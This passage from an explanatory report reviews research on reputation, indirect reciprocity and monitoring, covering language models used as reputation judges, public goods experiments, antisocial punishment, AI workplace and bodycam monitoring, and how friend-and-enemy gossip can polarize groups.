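Michel-Mata and colleagues then let people choose how many acts to look at, with no penalty for looking at more. The population usually settled on two, even when ten were available. People who look at more acts judge more accurately and cooperate slightly more with one another. But they are also more likely to think well of others, which lets those who look less refuse to help now and then without damaging their reputations. People may therefore ignore available information even when using it would be slightly better for the group.

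Finer-grained reputations also help sustain cooperation. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with numerical scores that rise or fall by one point after each act. People help anyone whose score is above a threshold, so a single misjudged act rarely changes how they treat someone. Four of the leading eight rules kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts.

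All of these results come from simplified models in which people mostly copy whoever earns more. The models show which ways of judging others could sustain cooperation in a group, but experiments are needed to find out whether real people judge in these ways.

### AI as the judge

AI can judge acts as well as record them. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 language models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or bad reputation. Almost all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a bad person but disagreed on whether refusing one was acceptable, which put these models somewhere between scoring and the mild rule. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to the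 stern rule.

Pires and colleagues then simulated a society that used these judgments. When everyone shared the same reputations, the stern rule produced about 96% cooperation, the mild rule 75%, the scoring rule 51% and the shunning rule 24%. Llama's judgments did best, but cooperation under them fell almost to zero when people held private opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgments were close to the scoring rule, kept cooperation at a moderate level under private opinions.

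Which AI judge is best depends on whether everyone uses the same one. A single platform that rates everybody comes close to public assessment. Its ratings would prevent opinions from drifting apart, but everyone would share its mistakes and have no second opinion that might reveal them. If people instead consult assistants that are set up differently, assessment is private again, and a stern judge could seriously damage cooperation.

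Instructions can change how a model judges, but not always for the better. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards scoring. That rule performs best under private assessment but worse than the mild and stern rules under public assessment. Nearly all the models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge differently.

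### Who does the watching

In the models so far, people get their information without effort. In reality someone has to watch, check and remember. This work is a shared good with a free-rider problem, because everyone would rather leave it to others. Online buyers, for example, benefit from sellers' ratings, but many don't leave any.

One way to learn people's reputations is to pay a specialist, such as a credit agency. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models two competing monitors who sell this information. Watching costs the monitors money, so they are tempted to watch only some interactions and invent plausible records for the rest. Their clients, the conditional cooperators, compare how well they do with each monitor and vote for the better one. The less popular monitor then copies its rival.

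The system collapsed under scoring. It could sustain cooperation under the mild and stern rules, even if the monitors made everything up at first, as long as enough people started as conditional cooperators and clients switched monitors more readily than they changed their own behaviour.

Monitors using the stern rule established cooperation more easily, but they had to keep watching closely even when monitoring was expensive. If two monitors disagreed about one person, anyone who helped that person also got a disputed reputation, so small inaccuracies multiplied. Under the mild rule, monitors could watch less as costs rose, and people cooperated more.

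Yet when a stern monitor competed with a mild one, the stern monitor won. The mild monitor's clients gave the stern monitor's clients more help than they got back, so the stern monitor's clients earned more. Competition between monitors can therefore favour the rule that needs more surveillance and produces less cooperation.

### Trust as checking less

People can also put less effort into monitoring by trusting one another. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring, which separates it from cooperation. Someone can cooperate while still checking everything a partner does, or can stop checking a partner who then cheats.

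They apply this definition to repeated games between the same two partners, so the reciprocity is direct. Each round of mutual cooperation adds 1 to each player's payoff, and checking what the partner did subtracts 0.25. A tit-for-tat player checks every round. A trusting player does the same until the partner has cooperated in three rounds, then checks only a quarter of the time. If she catches the partner defecting, she returns to tit-for-tat for good. Over 50 rounds with a reliable partner, checking reduces the tit-for-tat player's payoff by 12.5 and the trusting player's by about 3.7.

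Trusting players can be exploited, so Perret and colleagues included a strategy that cooperates until its partner stops checking regularly and then always defects. If the partner still checks a quarter of the time, this strategy defects for about four rounds on average before it is caught. Trusting players still did well, and at medium monitoring costs they were the most common type in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always earns more by defecting. Adding the trusting and exploiting strategies together raised cooperation in that game at every monitoring cost tested. It made little difference in games where each player does best by matching the other, because unconditional cooperators, who avoid the monitoring cost by never checking, spread once cooperation was established.

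Trust also protected cooperation from mistakes. If one tit-for-tat player defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two can keep punishing each other for many rounds. A trusting player does not notice most accidental defections and keeps cooperating. When players made occasional mistakes, the trust-based strategies raised cooperation in all three kinds of game that Perret and colleagues studied. The gain in the prisoner's dilemma was largest when players made mistakes 2–3% of the time.

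### When watching costs almost nothing

If AI makes watching nearly free, people have little reason to leave it to others. In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, monitors who can watch for free watch everything under both the mild and the stern rule. They would also save no money by inventing records, though they might still invent them out of favouritism or malice. Their monitors stay honest because clients can leave. People cannot do that when the watcher is their employer or the police, who don't depend on fees from those they watch.

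Perret and colleagues point out that even after seeing an act, it can be hard to tell whether it was cooperative, as when a buyer must work out whether goods are fake. They expect language models to make some of these judgments harder by writing convincing false reviews. AI may therefore make records of behavior easier to collect but harder to verify.

Trust saves people the effort of checking on each other, so it loses that purpose when checking is effortless. In Perret and colleagues' model, tit-for-tat becomes more common as checking gets easier. Trust also protects cooperation against mistakes, because people who aren't checking don't notice every lapse. People who see everything can keep that protection only by choosing to overlook some lapses, as the rule "look twice, forgive once" does. An automatic system that lowers someone's rating after every bad act would remove the protection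 unless its designers built in some tolerance.

Constant checking also hides why a partner behaves well. He might do so from decency or only because he is being watched, and his record looks the same either way. If people sometimes leave him unchecked and find out later how he behaved, they can learn which it is before the monitoring fails.

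## What experiments find when people's choices become visible

Models of reputation predict that people will contribute more to a shared good when others can see what they contribute. Economists have tested this mainly with repeated public goods games, varying what players learn about one another between rounds. Players usually contribute more when their choices are visible, but the increase is modest, and some kinds of information make them contribute less.

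### Showing choices or showing earnings

Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, combined 71 published studies of the public goods game, with 5,565 participants in 122 treatments, or versions of the game. In all of them, the same three or more people played several rounds together for real money, without talking. Groups averaged between five and six players, and games lasted about twelve rounds. Players contributed about 40% of their money.

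Some experimenters showed players what each member had contributed, while others showed what each had earned or only the group's total. Fiala and Suetens estimated the effect of each kind of information, controlling for group size and for how much each token in the pot returned to each player.

| What players learned after each round | Change in contributions, all games | Change in contributions, games returning less than 0.7 per token |
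|---|---|---|
| Each member's contribution | +6.1 points | +5.7 points |
| Each member's earnings | −12.3 points | −18.1 points |
| The group's total contribution | −1.6 points | +0.4 points |
| Their own earnings | +3.9 points | +2.0 points |

The points are percentage points of each player's starting money. In the game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, showing each member's contribution would raise contributions by a little over one token per player per round, while showing each member's earnings would lower them by more than three and a half tokens. The effects of showing the group's total or players' own earnings are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

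The evidence that showing people's earnings reduces cooperation is stronger than the evidence that showing their choices increases it. The effect of showing choices is only marginally significant in the low-return games. But only about one treatment in nine showed everyone's earnings, so the earnings result rests on few experiments. It held when Fiala and Suetens left out the studies designed to test the effects of information, which suggests that publication bias did not produce it.

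The difference is surprising because contributions and earnings contain the same information in this game. Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so if Ann contributed 15 tokens less than Bob, she earned exactly 15 more. Players must therefore be reacting to what they notice in the list they see, not to everything they could work out from it.

Fiala and Suetens offer three explanations for why contributions fall when players see each other's earnings. Players may copy whoever earned the most, who is always the person who contributed least, so the pot shrinks as more players do this. Seeing a list of earnings may also make them think about the money they could make. Or contributors may notice how unequal the outcomes are and no longer want to contribute. The data cannot separate these explanations, but players contribute no less in the first round when they merely know that they will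 see earnings later. Contributions fall only after players have seen the earnings, which fits copying well, although resentment over unequal outcomes would also take a round to build up.

An employer's software might record both what each person did for a project and what bonus they received. If staff behave like the players, the harm from publishing the bonuses could outweigh the benefit of publishing who did what.

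### When cooperation harms outsiders

Firms that keep their prices high together are also cooperating, at their customers' expense. Fiala and Suetens analysed 18 studies in which a total of 1,339 participants played competing firms and a computer played the buyers. They measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the price or output that purely self-interested firms would settle on and 1 is the one that maximises the firms' combined profit.

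Showing each firm's profits lowered collusion by 0.64 on this scale, while showing each firm's prices or output raised it by 0.49. The pattern matches the public goods game, except that here the public benefits when cooperation fails. A competition authority that publishes every firm's prices may therefore help firms collude, and so could software that tracks rivals' prices all day. Publishing profits might reduce collusion, at least among firms that never communicate. When firms could communicate, in an experiment by Gomez-Martinez and colleagues cited by Fiala and Suetens, visible profits led to more collusion.

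### How large the effect is in general

Researchers also study generosity in ways other than the public goods game. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 117 papers, with 788,164 participants, on acts that benefit others, such as giving money or blood, volunteering and voting. Their definition of observability included anything from a player's name and photograph on a screen to a picture of watching eyes on a wall.

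The correlation between being observable and behaving generously was 0.141, where 0 would mean no connection. If half of all participants behave generously, this corresponds to about 57% of those whom others can see and 43% of those whom nobody can see. In studies outside the laboratory, the correlation was 0.077, or roughly 54% against 46%.

Results varied enormously between studies, and some, including one on charitable giving in Morocco, found that visibility reduced generosity. Bradley and colleagues looked for the conditions that made the effect larger:

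- When people expected their choice to affect how others would treat them later in the experiment, the correlation was 0.248. Otherwise it was 0.119.
- When people made repeated choices it was 0.269, compared with 0.106 for single choices.
- It was 0.251 in games about a common resource or pot, which usually involve a group, and 0.119 in bargaining games, which usually involve two people.

All three conditions fit the theory that people are protecting a reputation they will need again. But the conditions tend to occur together, and when Bradley and colleagues analysed them jointly, only repetition still made a clear difference. About 80% of the studies came from Western industrialised countries.

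The correlation was higher when the observers were bystanders with no part in the game (0.352) than when they were fellow players (0.154), which does not fit the theory that people who can return a favour have the most influence. Only 12 results involved bystanders. In one of those experiments the observers stood directly behind the players, so close attention may be part of the explanation. Bradley and colleagues also suggest that players may have wondered what would happen if they met the observer again outside the laboratory.

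People responded about as strongly when others knew them only by an identification number (0.167) as when others saw their name or face (0.172). An account that keeps the same pseudonym may therefore put its owner under much of the pressure that a real name would, as long as people can follow the account from one act to the next.

Being observed does not always make people act more responsibly. *Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020), whose analysis plan was published in advance, had participants choose repeatedly between finishing a laboratory session sooner and saving electricity that a bank of lights would otherwise waste. Participants with real observers in the room saved no more electricity than the others. The result may differ from earlier findings because saving electricity took participants' time, while earlier studies had mostly used acts of generosity that required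 little sacrifice and artificial signs of being watched.

### When people can choose their partners

In many groups, a bad record can lose people their partners, which is a punishment that takes little effort to impose.

*The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation* (Gallo and Yan, 2015) reports an online experiment with 364 people. In each round, players first made or cut links and then decided whether to contribute. A contribution cost the giver money and benefited everyone linked to that person. In the basic version, players could see the past choices of only the people they were linked to, and could not see how others were linked. Other versions showed players everyone's past choices, the whole map of links, or both.

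Cooperation was almost twice as high when all players could see everyone's record, according to the University of Cambridge. Showing them only the map of links between players made no difference. Adding the map to the records did not raise total cooperation further, but the most cooperative players formed their own community. They cut their links to less cooperative players and refused those players' offers to reconnect. Interactions within this community were worth 23% more than those among the players outside it.

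Gallo approved of the exclusion, saying the excluded players had arguably brought it on themselves, but he said the same pattern would be undesirable if people sorted themselves by something neutral, such as an accent. The experiment's rules would have allowed such sorting because players could cut links for any reason, but they could see only each other's contributions.

*Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which 156 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs within groups of six. Participants who learned the results of every pair in their group cooperated no more than those who learned only their own. Gallo and Yan's players could drop anyone whose record they disliked, which may be why records mattered there. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* supports this explanation. When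 people in that experiment competed to be chosen as partners based on their reputations, cooperation rose sharply in both the smaller and the larger groups. Participants also expected more cooperation from others and saw less conflict in the group.

Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, found that cooperation fell significantly when players could not be sure that the records were accurate. Where links between players changed quickly, players became more lenient about whom they kept as partners, and cooperators found it harder to form their own groups. Forgiveness helps in Michel-Mata and colleagues' model because it offsets errors of judgment, but in this experiment the uncertainty that made players more forgiving also protected free riders.

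### A field experiment with neighbours

Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, studied the question outside the laboratory. They worked with Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that wanted customers to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when the grid was under strain. Households that joined accepted some discomfort, which lowered the risk of a blackout for everyone on the grid.

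The team sent letters to residents of 15 housing associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, while others asked only for a code from the letter. Residents did not know they were in an experiment.

| Residents | Signed up by code | Signed up by name |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,408 | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
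| In row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |

The named sign-up sheets almost tripled participation. The utility had previously offered customers $25 to join and expected the money to work far better than publicity. Yoeli and colleagues estimate that the payment raised sign-ups by only about 0.9 percentage points. If larger payments worked in proportion, matching the effect of the named sheets would have taken $174, though this extrapolates far beyond a payment that had little effect.

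The effect was concentrated among people who would keep meeting their neighbours. It was large for owners and for people in apartment buildings, where the sheets were also easier to notice, but not statistically significant for renters or people in houses. Owners and renters differ in other ways, but the result held after Yoeli and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, past electricity use and missed payments, among other things.

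Residents who signed up by code were anonymous only to their neighbours, because the utility had to install the devices and could identify households from their codes. The utility therefore saw everyone's choice under both conditions, and sign-ups rose when neighbours could see those choices too. When only the utility could see them, the sign-up rate was 3%, and the utility had no reason to hold a refusal against anyone.

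More than 91% of residents still did not join the scheme when sign-up sheets asked for names. The evidence that people joined because they saw it as a shared good is also weaker than the headline result. A further 1,005 residents received letters that did not mention the benefit to others. Among them, 6.1% signed up where sheets used codes and 8.6% where sheets used names, a difference that could be chance. Named sheets drew about the same share of people with either letter, but anonymous sheets drew a smaller share when the letter appealed to the common good.

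Yoeli and colleagues suggest other uses for the same pressure, such as colour-coding the licence plates of wasteful cars or publishing each household's electricity use. They acknowledge that the benefits must be weighed against people's privacy, and note that companies and government agencies could publish their own emissions or waste without exposing any individual. AI makes this kind of disclosure easier too, since software that can process a million citizens' posts can also process an agency's accounts.

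### When people punish the generous

The effect of visibility on cooperation depends on people's norms. Yoeli and colleagues describe a US laboratory experiment in which contributions were high when players could see what others gave and treat them accordingly in a second game. The gain disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment with students in Romania, because players there did not hold low contributions against one another.

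In some places, people punish those who contribute a lot. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and saw each other's contributions in both. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target. Players did not learn who had punished them.

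Herrmann and colleagues call it antisocial punishment when someone punishes a member who contributed as much as they did or more. Students in Boston hardly did this at all. In Muscat and Athens, where it was most common, they punished generous members about as much as free riders. The consequences for contributions were large:

| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Average contribution with punishment (out of 20) |
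|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over time in almost every city, even though everyone could see them. With punishment, they held steady or rose, but their levels varied widely between cities. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this design in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

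Students contributed less in cities where they did more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The same pattern held among groups within a city. After adjusting for differences between cities, each extra point of antisocial punishment in a group was associated with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed per player per round, while each extra point of punishment of free riders was associated with about half a token more.

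Revenge is the most likely motive for punishing generous members. Players who had been punished in one round tended to punish generous members in the next, presumably because they guessed that these members had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players may dislike do-gooders who make them look bad, and that some may punish anyone who behaves differently from the rest. Whatever the motive, players who can see each member's contribution can pick out the most generous member as easily as the free rider.

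Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment and formal law work best together. This suggests that giving neighbours cameras and ratings would not make up for bad courts, and would probably do the most damage in the places that have them.

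The evidence is correlational, however, so causation could run the other way or something else could explain the pattern. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how many people cooperated in an experimental prisoner's dilemma and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was common, the opposite of the pattern across cities. This result suggests that antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation in some cities, rather than result from it. The samples are also too small and narrow to represent a city, let alone a country, since each consists of a few dozen students.

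### How far this carries over to AI monitoring

The players in these games were strangers in small groups, and their choices had no consequences after they left. Most real monitoring involves more people and lasts longer. Hauser et al. (2016) tested larger groups, with 646 people playing in groups averaging 39 members. In each of 20 rounds, players contributed to a common pot and then chose how to treat two other members of their group. They used these pairwise dealings to enforce contributions to the pot. A large group can therefore sustain contributions without everyone watching everyone, if each free rider has a few neighbours who know what he did and can respond.

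Long-term effects are harder to judge. Repetition strengthened the effect in Bradley and colleagues' data, but a dozen rounds in an afternoon are very different from a record that lasts for years. A player who kept all his tokens in round three could start again in another experiment the next day. These experiments don't show whether people with permanent records would behave better because they have more to lose, or give up trying because a bad record is already beyond repair.

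The largest gap in these experiments is that they don't test unequal power. Herrmann and colleagues' players all started with the same money and paid the same price to punish, and anyone could be punished in turn. An employer who docks someone's pay for a low rating saves money, and the employee can't dock the employer's pay in return. We can learn something from these experiments about neighbours, colleagues of equal rank or club members who share a monitoring tool, but much less about a tool that a boss or a government uses to monitor people who cannot leave.

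The watcher may also be a machine. People seem to care less about machines than about one another, at least as partners. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found that people were much less generous towards artificial partners than towards human ones and had a slightly weaker sense that someone was there. This suggests that people would not be embarrassed to be watched by a program alone. A program that reports to a manager is different, because the manager's opinion matters whether a person or a program collected the evidence.

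Experiments on AI as an overseer have had mixed results so far. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites work showing that people dislike electronic surveillance more than surveillance by humans, and that employees who resent it are more inclined to misbehave at work. It recommends clear rules so that people see the software as replacing human surveillance rather than adding to it. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that earlier experiments contradict one another, with some finding higher productivity under AI managers, especially among workers who expected human managers to be biased. Many of these experiments used imaginary scenarios or single tasks, so participants didn't feel watched in real time or get used to repeated ratings. In the paper's own experiment, workers accepted lower pay from an AI without losing motivation,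 which may benefit employers more than workers.

Police body cameras provide a test outside the laboratory. Officers record far more footage than supervisors can watch, so some departments have bought software from Truleo that reviews all of it. In Aurora, Colorado, incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to a summary by university researchers that The Denver Post obtained. This drop was much larger than the effect of visibility in most of the experiments above, and the officers' superiors could act on the results. The city still let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse the following March.

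The software presumably counted the incidents itself, so officers could have improved their scores by learning what it counts. Some officers told researchers that they deliberately tailored their behaviour to Truleo's rules, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). One rule gives officers points for professionalism when they use more than 25 words to explain something. Adams, one of the researchers, wondered whether it matters if officers change their behaviour without changing their attitudes.

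The officer's motives may not matter much for swearing and threats, since a member of the public is better off without them either way. They matter more for the 25 words, because a long explanation can be a bad one. In the public goods game, a token in the pot is the contribution itself, so nobody can fake one. An AI that rates professionalism, helpfulness or teamwork has to rely on signs of these qualities, which people can produce without having the qualities themselves.

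## How reputation can split a population into hostile groups

People judge one another by the company they keep as well as by what they do. If Ann has never met Bob, she may ask her friends about him, and she may think better of him if she hears that someone she dislikes can't stand him. Reputations that spread this way can divide a population into hostile camps, even if its members all started out alike.

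### The four friend-and-enemy rules

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that people come to like those who share their attitudes towards a third party and dislike those who don't. His theory is usually put as four rules:

- Your friend's friend is your friend.
- Your friend's enemy is your enemy.
- Your enemy's friend is your enemy.
- Your enemy's enemy is your friend.

If everyone knows everyone else and all relationships obey these rules, the population forms either two hostile camps or a single group. Ann's friends must be friends with one another by the first rule, her enemies must be friends with one another by the fourth, and each of her friends must be an enemy of each of her enemies. If she has no enemies, everyone belongs to one group. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026), in *Structural balance in complex networks*, a review of this theory, point out that a perfectly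 consistent society can be polarized. Without the fourth rule, enemies of enemies can also be enemies, and a population can settle into any number of groups.

### A simulation of gossip

The psychologists Jörg Gross and Carsten De Dreu simulated the rules in 2019. Each agent's opinion of every other agent starts at 0 and can range from −1 (enemy) to 1 (friend). Agents meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. When both cooperate, each one's opinion of the other rises by 0.3. When one defects, the other's opinion of it falls by 0.3.

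Before choosing, an agent asks all the others what they think of its partner, and multiplies each answer by its own relationship with whoever gave it. Suppose that Ann meets Bob for the first time and asks four people about him:

| Ann asks | Ann's relationship with them | Their opinion of Bob | Rule | Effect on Bob's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | +0.6 | +0.3 | friend of a friend | +0.18 |
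| Dan | +0.6 | −0.6 | enemy of a friend | −0.36 |
| Erin | −0.3 | +0.3 | friend of an enemy | −0.09 |
| Frank | −0.9 | −0.6 | enemy of an enemy | +0.54 |

Bob's total is 0.27. The model converts a total *t* into a chance of cooperating, 1/(1 + e^(−*t*/0.2)), so Ann has about a 79% chance of cooperating with him. If she listened only to her friends, Carol and Dan, his total would be −0.18 and the chance would be about 29%. Frank's dislike of Bob accounts for most of the difference.

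Gross and De Dreu ran the simulation with 10 to 120 agents. When all the agents used all four rules, they split into two opposed camps in 93% of runs and formed one large group in 7%. Agents cooperated within their camp and defected against the other. Since they all followed the same rules from the same starting point, the boundary between the camps was arbitrary and depended on who happened to cooperate in the early meetings. Gossip then spread the resulting reputations.

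Agents who listened only to friends formed many small communities that did not cooperate with one another. Replacing a tenth of them with agents who used all four rules merged many of these communities into much larger ones. At this stage, cooperation and polarization both rose as the groups grew, and the agents who listened only to friends benefited too.

### Why the camps collapse

Gross and De Dreu then added free riders, who always defect, and let agents copy strategies that earned more. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 4. The fourth rule prevented populations that used all four rules from keeping the free riders out.

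Suppose 99 agents have split into camps of 45 and 54, and all of them strongly dislike a lone free rider. An agent in the smaller camp counts her own side's 45 bad opinions, including her own, against him. She counts the other side's 54 bad opinions in his favour because they come from her enemies. She therefore helps him, however often he cheats her. An agent who listened only to friends would hear nothing good about him and refuse to help.

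Agents who listened only to friends could resist free riders, but their communities were so small that overall cooperation stayed low. Cooperation was high only when these agents coexisted with agents who used all four rules, and then only for a time. A few agents who used all four rules would connect the small communities, benefit from doing so and become more common, until the population had polarized. Free riders then took over and the opposing groups dissolved. Eventually, agents who listened only to friends built small communities again and the cycle restarted.

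Gross and De Dreu's result on memory is the most relevant to AI. In a population of 100, they compared agents who could remember only their 33 or 66 strongest relationships (their best friends and worst enemies) with agents who remembered everyone. Cooperation rose by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra relationship agents could remember. But the cycle of community building, polarization and collapse also sped up, from 6 cycles per 1,000 generations when agents remembered 33 relationships to 19 when they remembered 66 and 24 when they remembered everyone. Agents with larger memories were also more likely to use all four rules.

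AI gives people something like a larger memory by making it easy to look up who has praised, attacked or fallen out with whom. The comparison is limited, because these are simulations whose generations don't correspond to any number of years, and whose agents pass on opinions of one another but keep no record of what anyone did. Gross and De Dreu expect the four rules to matter most when acts are hard to observe but opinions are easy to exchange. A system that shows what people did might therefore make the rules matter less, while one that circulates opinions would make them matter more.

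### Division without enemies

Groups can also separate because they hear different gossip. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models a population in which people in the same gossip group agree about everyone's reputation, but different groups can disagree. Someone may help a member of another group and get nothing back because that group thinks badly of him. In the model, cooperation is more stable when people deal mainly with their own group. Under the stern rule, which condemns anyone who helps a person in bad standing, cooperation could survive among very insular groups even with five groups in the population. So people with different sources of information gain from keeping apart, and a record that every group could see and trust would remove that incentive.

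Having more friends may divide people too. *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies* (Thurner, Hofer and Korbel, 2025) models people who keep comparing opinions with their friends. Above a critical number of close ties, the modelled society abruptly became strongly polarized. Thurner's explanation, in the Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization*, is that someone with two friends puts up with a lot to keep them, while someone with five can more easily drop one. The model is meant to explain why many Western countries have become more polarized while people's close ties have at least doubled. *More social interactions, more polarization?* (2026), a letter in the same journal, replied that the evidence for this is missing.

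### Do people follow the rules?

The best evidence comes from villages. Isakov, Fowler and colleagues (2019), in *The Structure of Negative Social Ties in Rural Village Networks*, asked 24,696 people in 176 isolated Honduran villages whom they were friends with and whom they did not get on with. They then compared the ratio of friends to enemies in each position with the ratio in random networks:

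| Third person | What the rules predict | What villagers tended to be | Strength of the tendency, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's friend | friend | friend | 3.6 times |
| Friend's enemy | enemy | enemy | 4.8 times |
| Enemy's friend | enemy | enemy | 5.8 times |
| Enemy's enemy | friend | enemy | 1.6 times |

The fourth rule, that the enemy of an enemy is a friend, failed. Villagers who shared an enemy often disliked each other as well, perhaps because people have to know someone to dislike them. In the simulations, this rule produces exactly two camps and lets free riders in, so real communities may be less prone to both problems.

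The random networks may have influenced this result. They kept the number of friendly and hostile ties in each village but did not account for some people being more quarrelsome than others. According to Physics World, Kovács and Hao built a comparison that accounts for how friendly each person is, and found that real networks follow the rules more than chance would predict.

The fourth rule also requires people to know who dislikes whom, and villagers often don't. When one villager named another as a friend, the other named them back 33.6% of the time, compared with only 5.1% for dislike. Isakov and colleagues suggest that people tell others they like them but keep quiet about dislike. They also cite a study of a website where users could label one another "friend" or "foe", which found that the enemy of an enemy did tend to be a friend. The website differed from a village in many other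 ways, such as letting users name as many foes as they liked, but the contrast suggests that enmities may draw people into camps more strongly when everyone can see them.

A community's relationships may fit the rules of social balance even if its members aren't thinking about their enemies' enemies. In an experiment with 480 people, Galesic, Olsson and colleagues found that the balanced pattern can arise when people attend only to their own direct relationships (*Experimental evidence confirms that triadic social balance can be achieved*, 2025). Hiding who is friends with whom might therefore not prevent camps from forming.

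Enmities don't always divide a community. Ghasemian and Christakis found in *The structure and function of antagonistic ties in village social networks* that hostile ties were spread more widely across villages than friendly ones, carried information just as well, and could reduce the polarization of ideas. Vaccario and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the rules is strongest for groups of three and weakest for whole societies.

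The US Congress is the clearest case of a whole system moving towards two camps. Several measures based on members' votes or co-sponsorship of bills show polarization rising steadily from 1979 to 2016. Members can observe one another unusually well because their parties and votes are public, but this was already true in 1979, so visibility alone can't explain the rise.

Two clear camps can make some joint decisions easier. Vaccario and colleagues describe a study of European parliaments in which governments took longer to form after an election when the parties did not divide neatly into two sides. But a divided population finds it harder to resist a ruler. In Weingast's model, citizens must agree on when to act together, and two camps that distrust each other's friends will probably struggle to agree.

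### When players can see one another's politics

An online experiment published in 2023 tested whether visible allegiances divide people, and whether the answer depends on what else they can see. It placed 1,073 Americans in 40 networks of about 27 people. In each round, players could send up to 50 units of money to each of their partners, who received double. Every four rounds, they could drop a partner and approach a new one. Everybody had a reputation score, based on how much they had sent in the previous three rounds, but the scores covered different things in the four versions:

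| Version | Could players see one another's party? | What the score covered |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | treatment of everyone |
| Combined | yes | treatment of everyone |
| Own party only | yes | treatment of the player's own party |
| Separate | yes | treatment of each party, as two scores |

In the combined and own-party versions, players favoured their own party in the early rounds and the networks became politically segregated. In the separate version, segregation did not differ significantly from the control, where nobody knew anyone's politics.

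A combined score can hide party bias because it averages what a person sends to members of both parties. A Democrat with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican partners scores 30 if she sends 50 units to each Democrat and 10 to each Republican, but also if she sends 30 to everybody. A Republican can't tell these cases apart from the score and may rely on the party label instead. Because people favoured their own party, partners from the other party in the own-party version had to send 14.4 more units to be as likely to keep their place, and potential partners from the other party needed a score 23 points higher to be as likely to receive an offer. In the combined version, the gap for potential partners was 18.4 points.

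The experiment partly supports the simulation. When people could see who was on which side, they sorted themselves into groups, even though they could earn just as much from the other side. Other results contradict it. Under the third rule, a Republican who is generous to Democrats should lose Republican friends, but players in the separate version preferred members of their own party who treated the other party well. Cooperation also didn't collapse, and by the end it was high in all four versions, although the networks in two of them had divided.

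These results may not apply to bitter political conflict. Players could earn money by cooperating with either side, and nobody could spread false gossip because the scores came from actual payments. The researchers leave open whether the differences between the versions would persist where people see one side's gain as the other's loss, as they often do on social media.

### When strangers talk about what divides them

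Werner and Andres (2024), in *Destructive Communication*, tested whether a conversation still builds trust between people who know they disagree. They paired 306 Americans to play a trust game once. The first player could send the second up to 10 points, which the experimenters tripled. The second player either split everything equally or kept it all. In half of the versions, the pair could chat freely for three minutes before playing.

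Some players knew nothing about their partners. Others had chosen between two groups labelled C and L, and always met someone from the other group. For some of these players the letters meant nothing, while for others they stood for pro-choice and pro-life, the two sides of the American abortion debate. The table gives the average number of points that first players sent:

| Partner | Without a chat | With a chat |
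|---|---|---|
| No groups | 4.33 | 7.02 |
| Other group, letters without meaning | 4.20 | 6.92 |
| Other side of the abortion debate | 5.09 | 5.27 |

Knowing that a partner held the opposite view on abortion did not reduce trust, but it cancelled the large benefit of talking. Second players who knew of the disagreement were less willing to share after a chat than without one.

The topic of conversation seems to have made the difference. Among the 72 opposed pairs who chatted, about 28% discussed how to play the game and sent 7.75 points on average, as much as pairs who discussed it in the other versions. About 24% talked about abortion and sent only 3.21 points. The pairs chose their own topics, so those who talked about abortion may have trusted each other less to begin with. Each group also had only about 20 pairs or fewer.

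This experiment doesn't test the four rules, because players met once and had no friends or reputations in common. It does show that a visible allegiance need not cause distrust between people who can't choose their partners. Players in the network experiment could choose, and many chose partners from their own side.

### What to make visible

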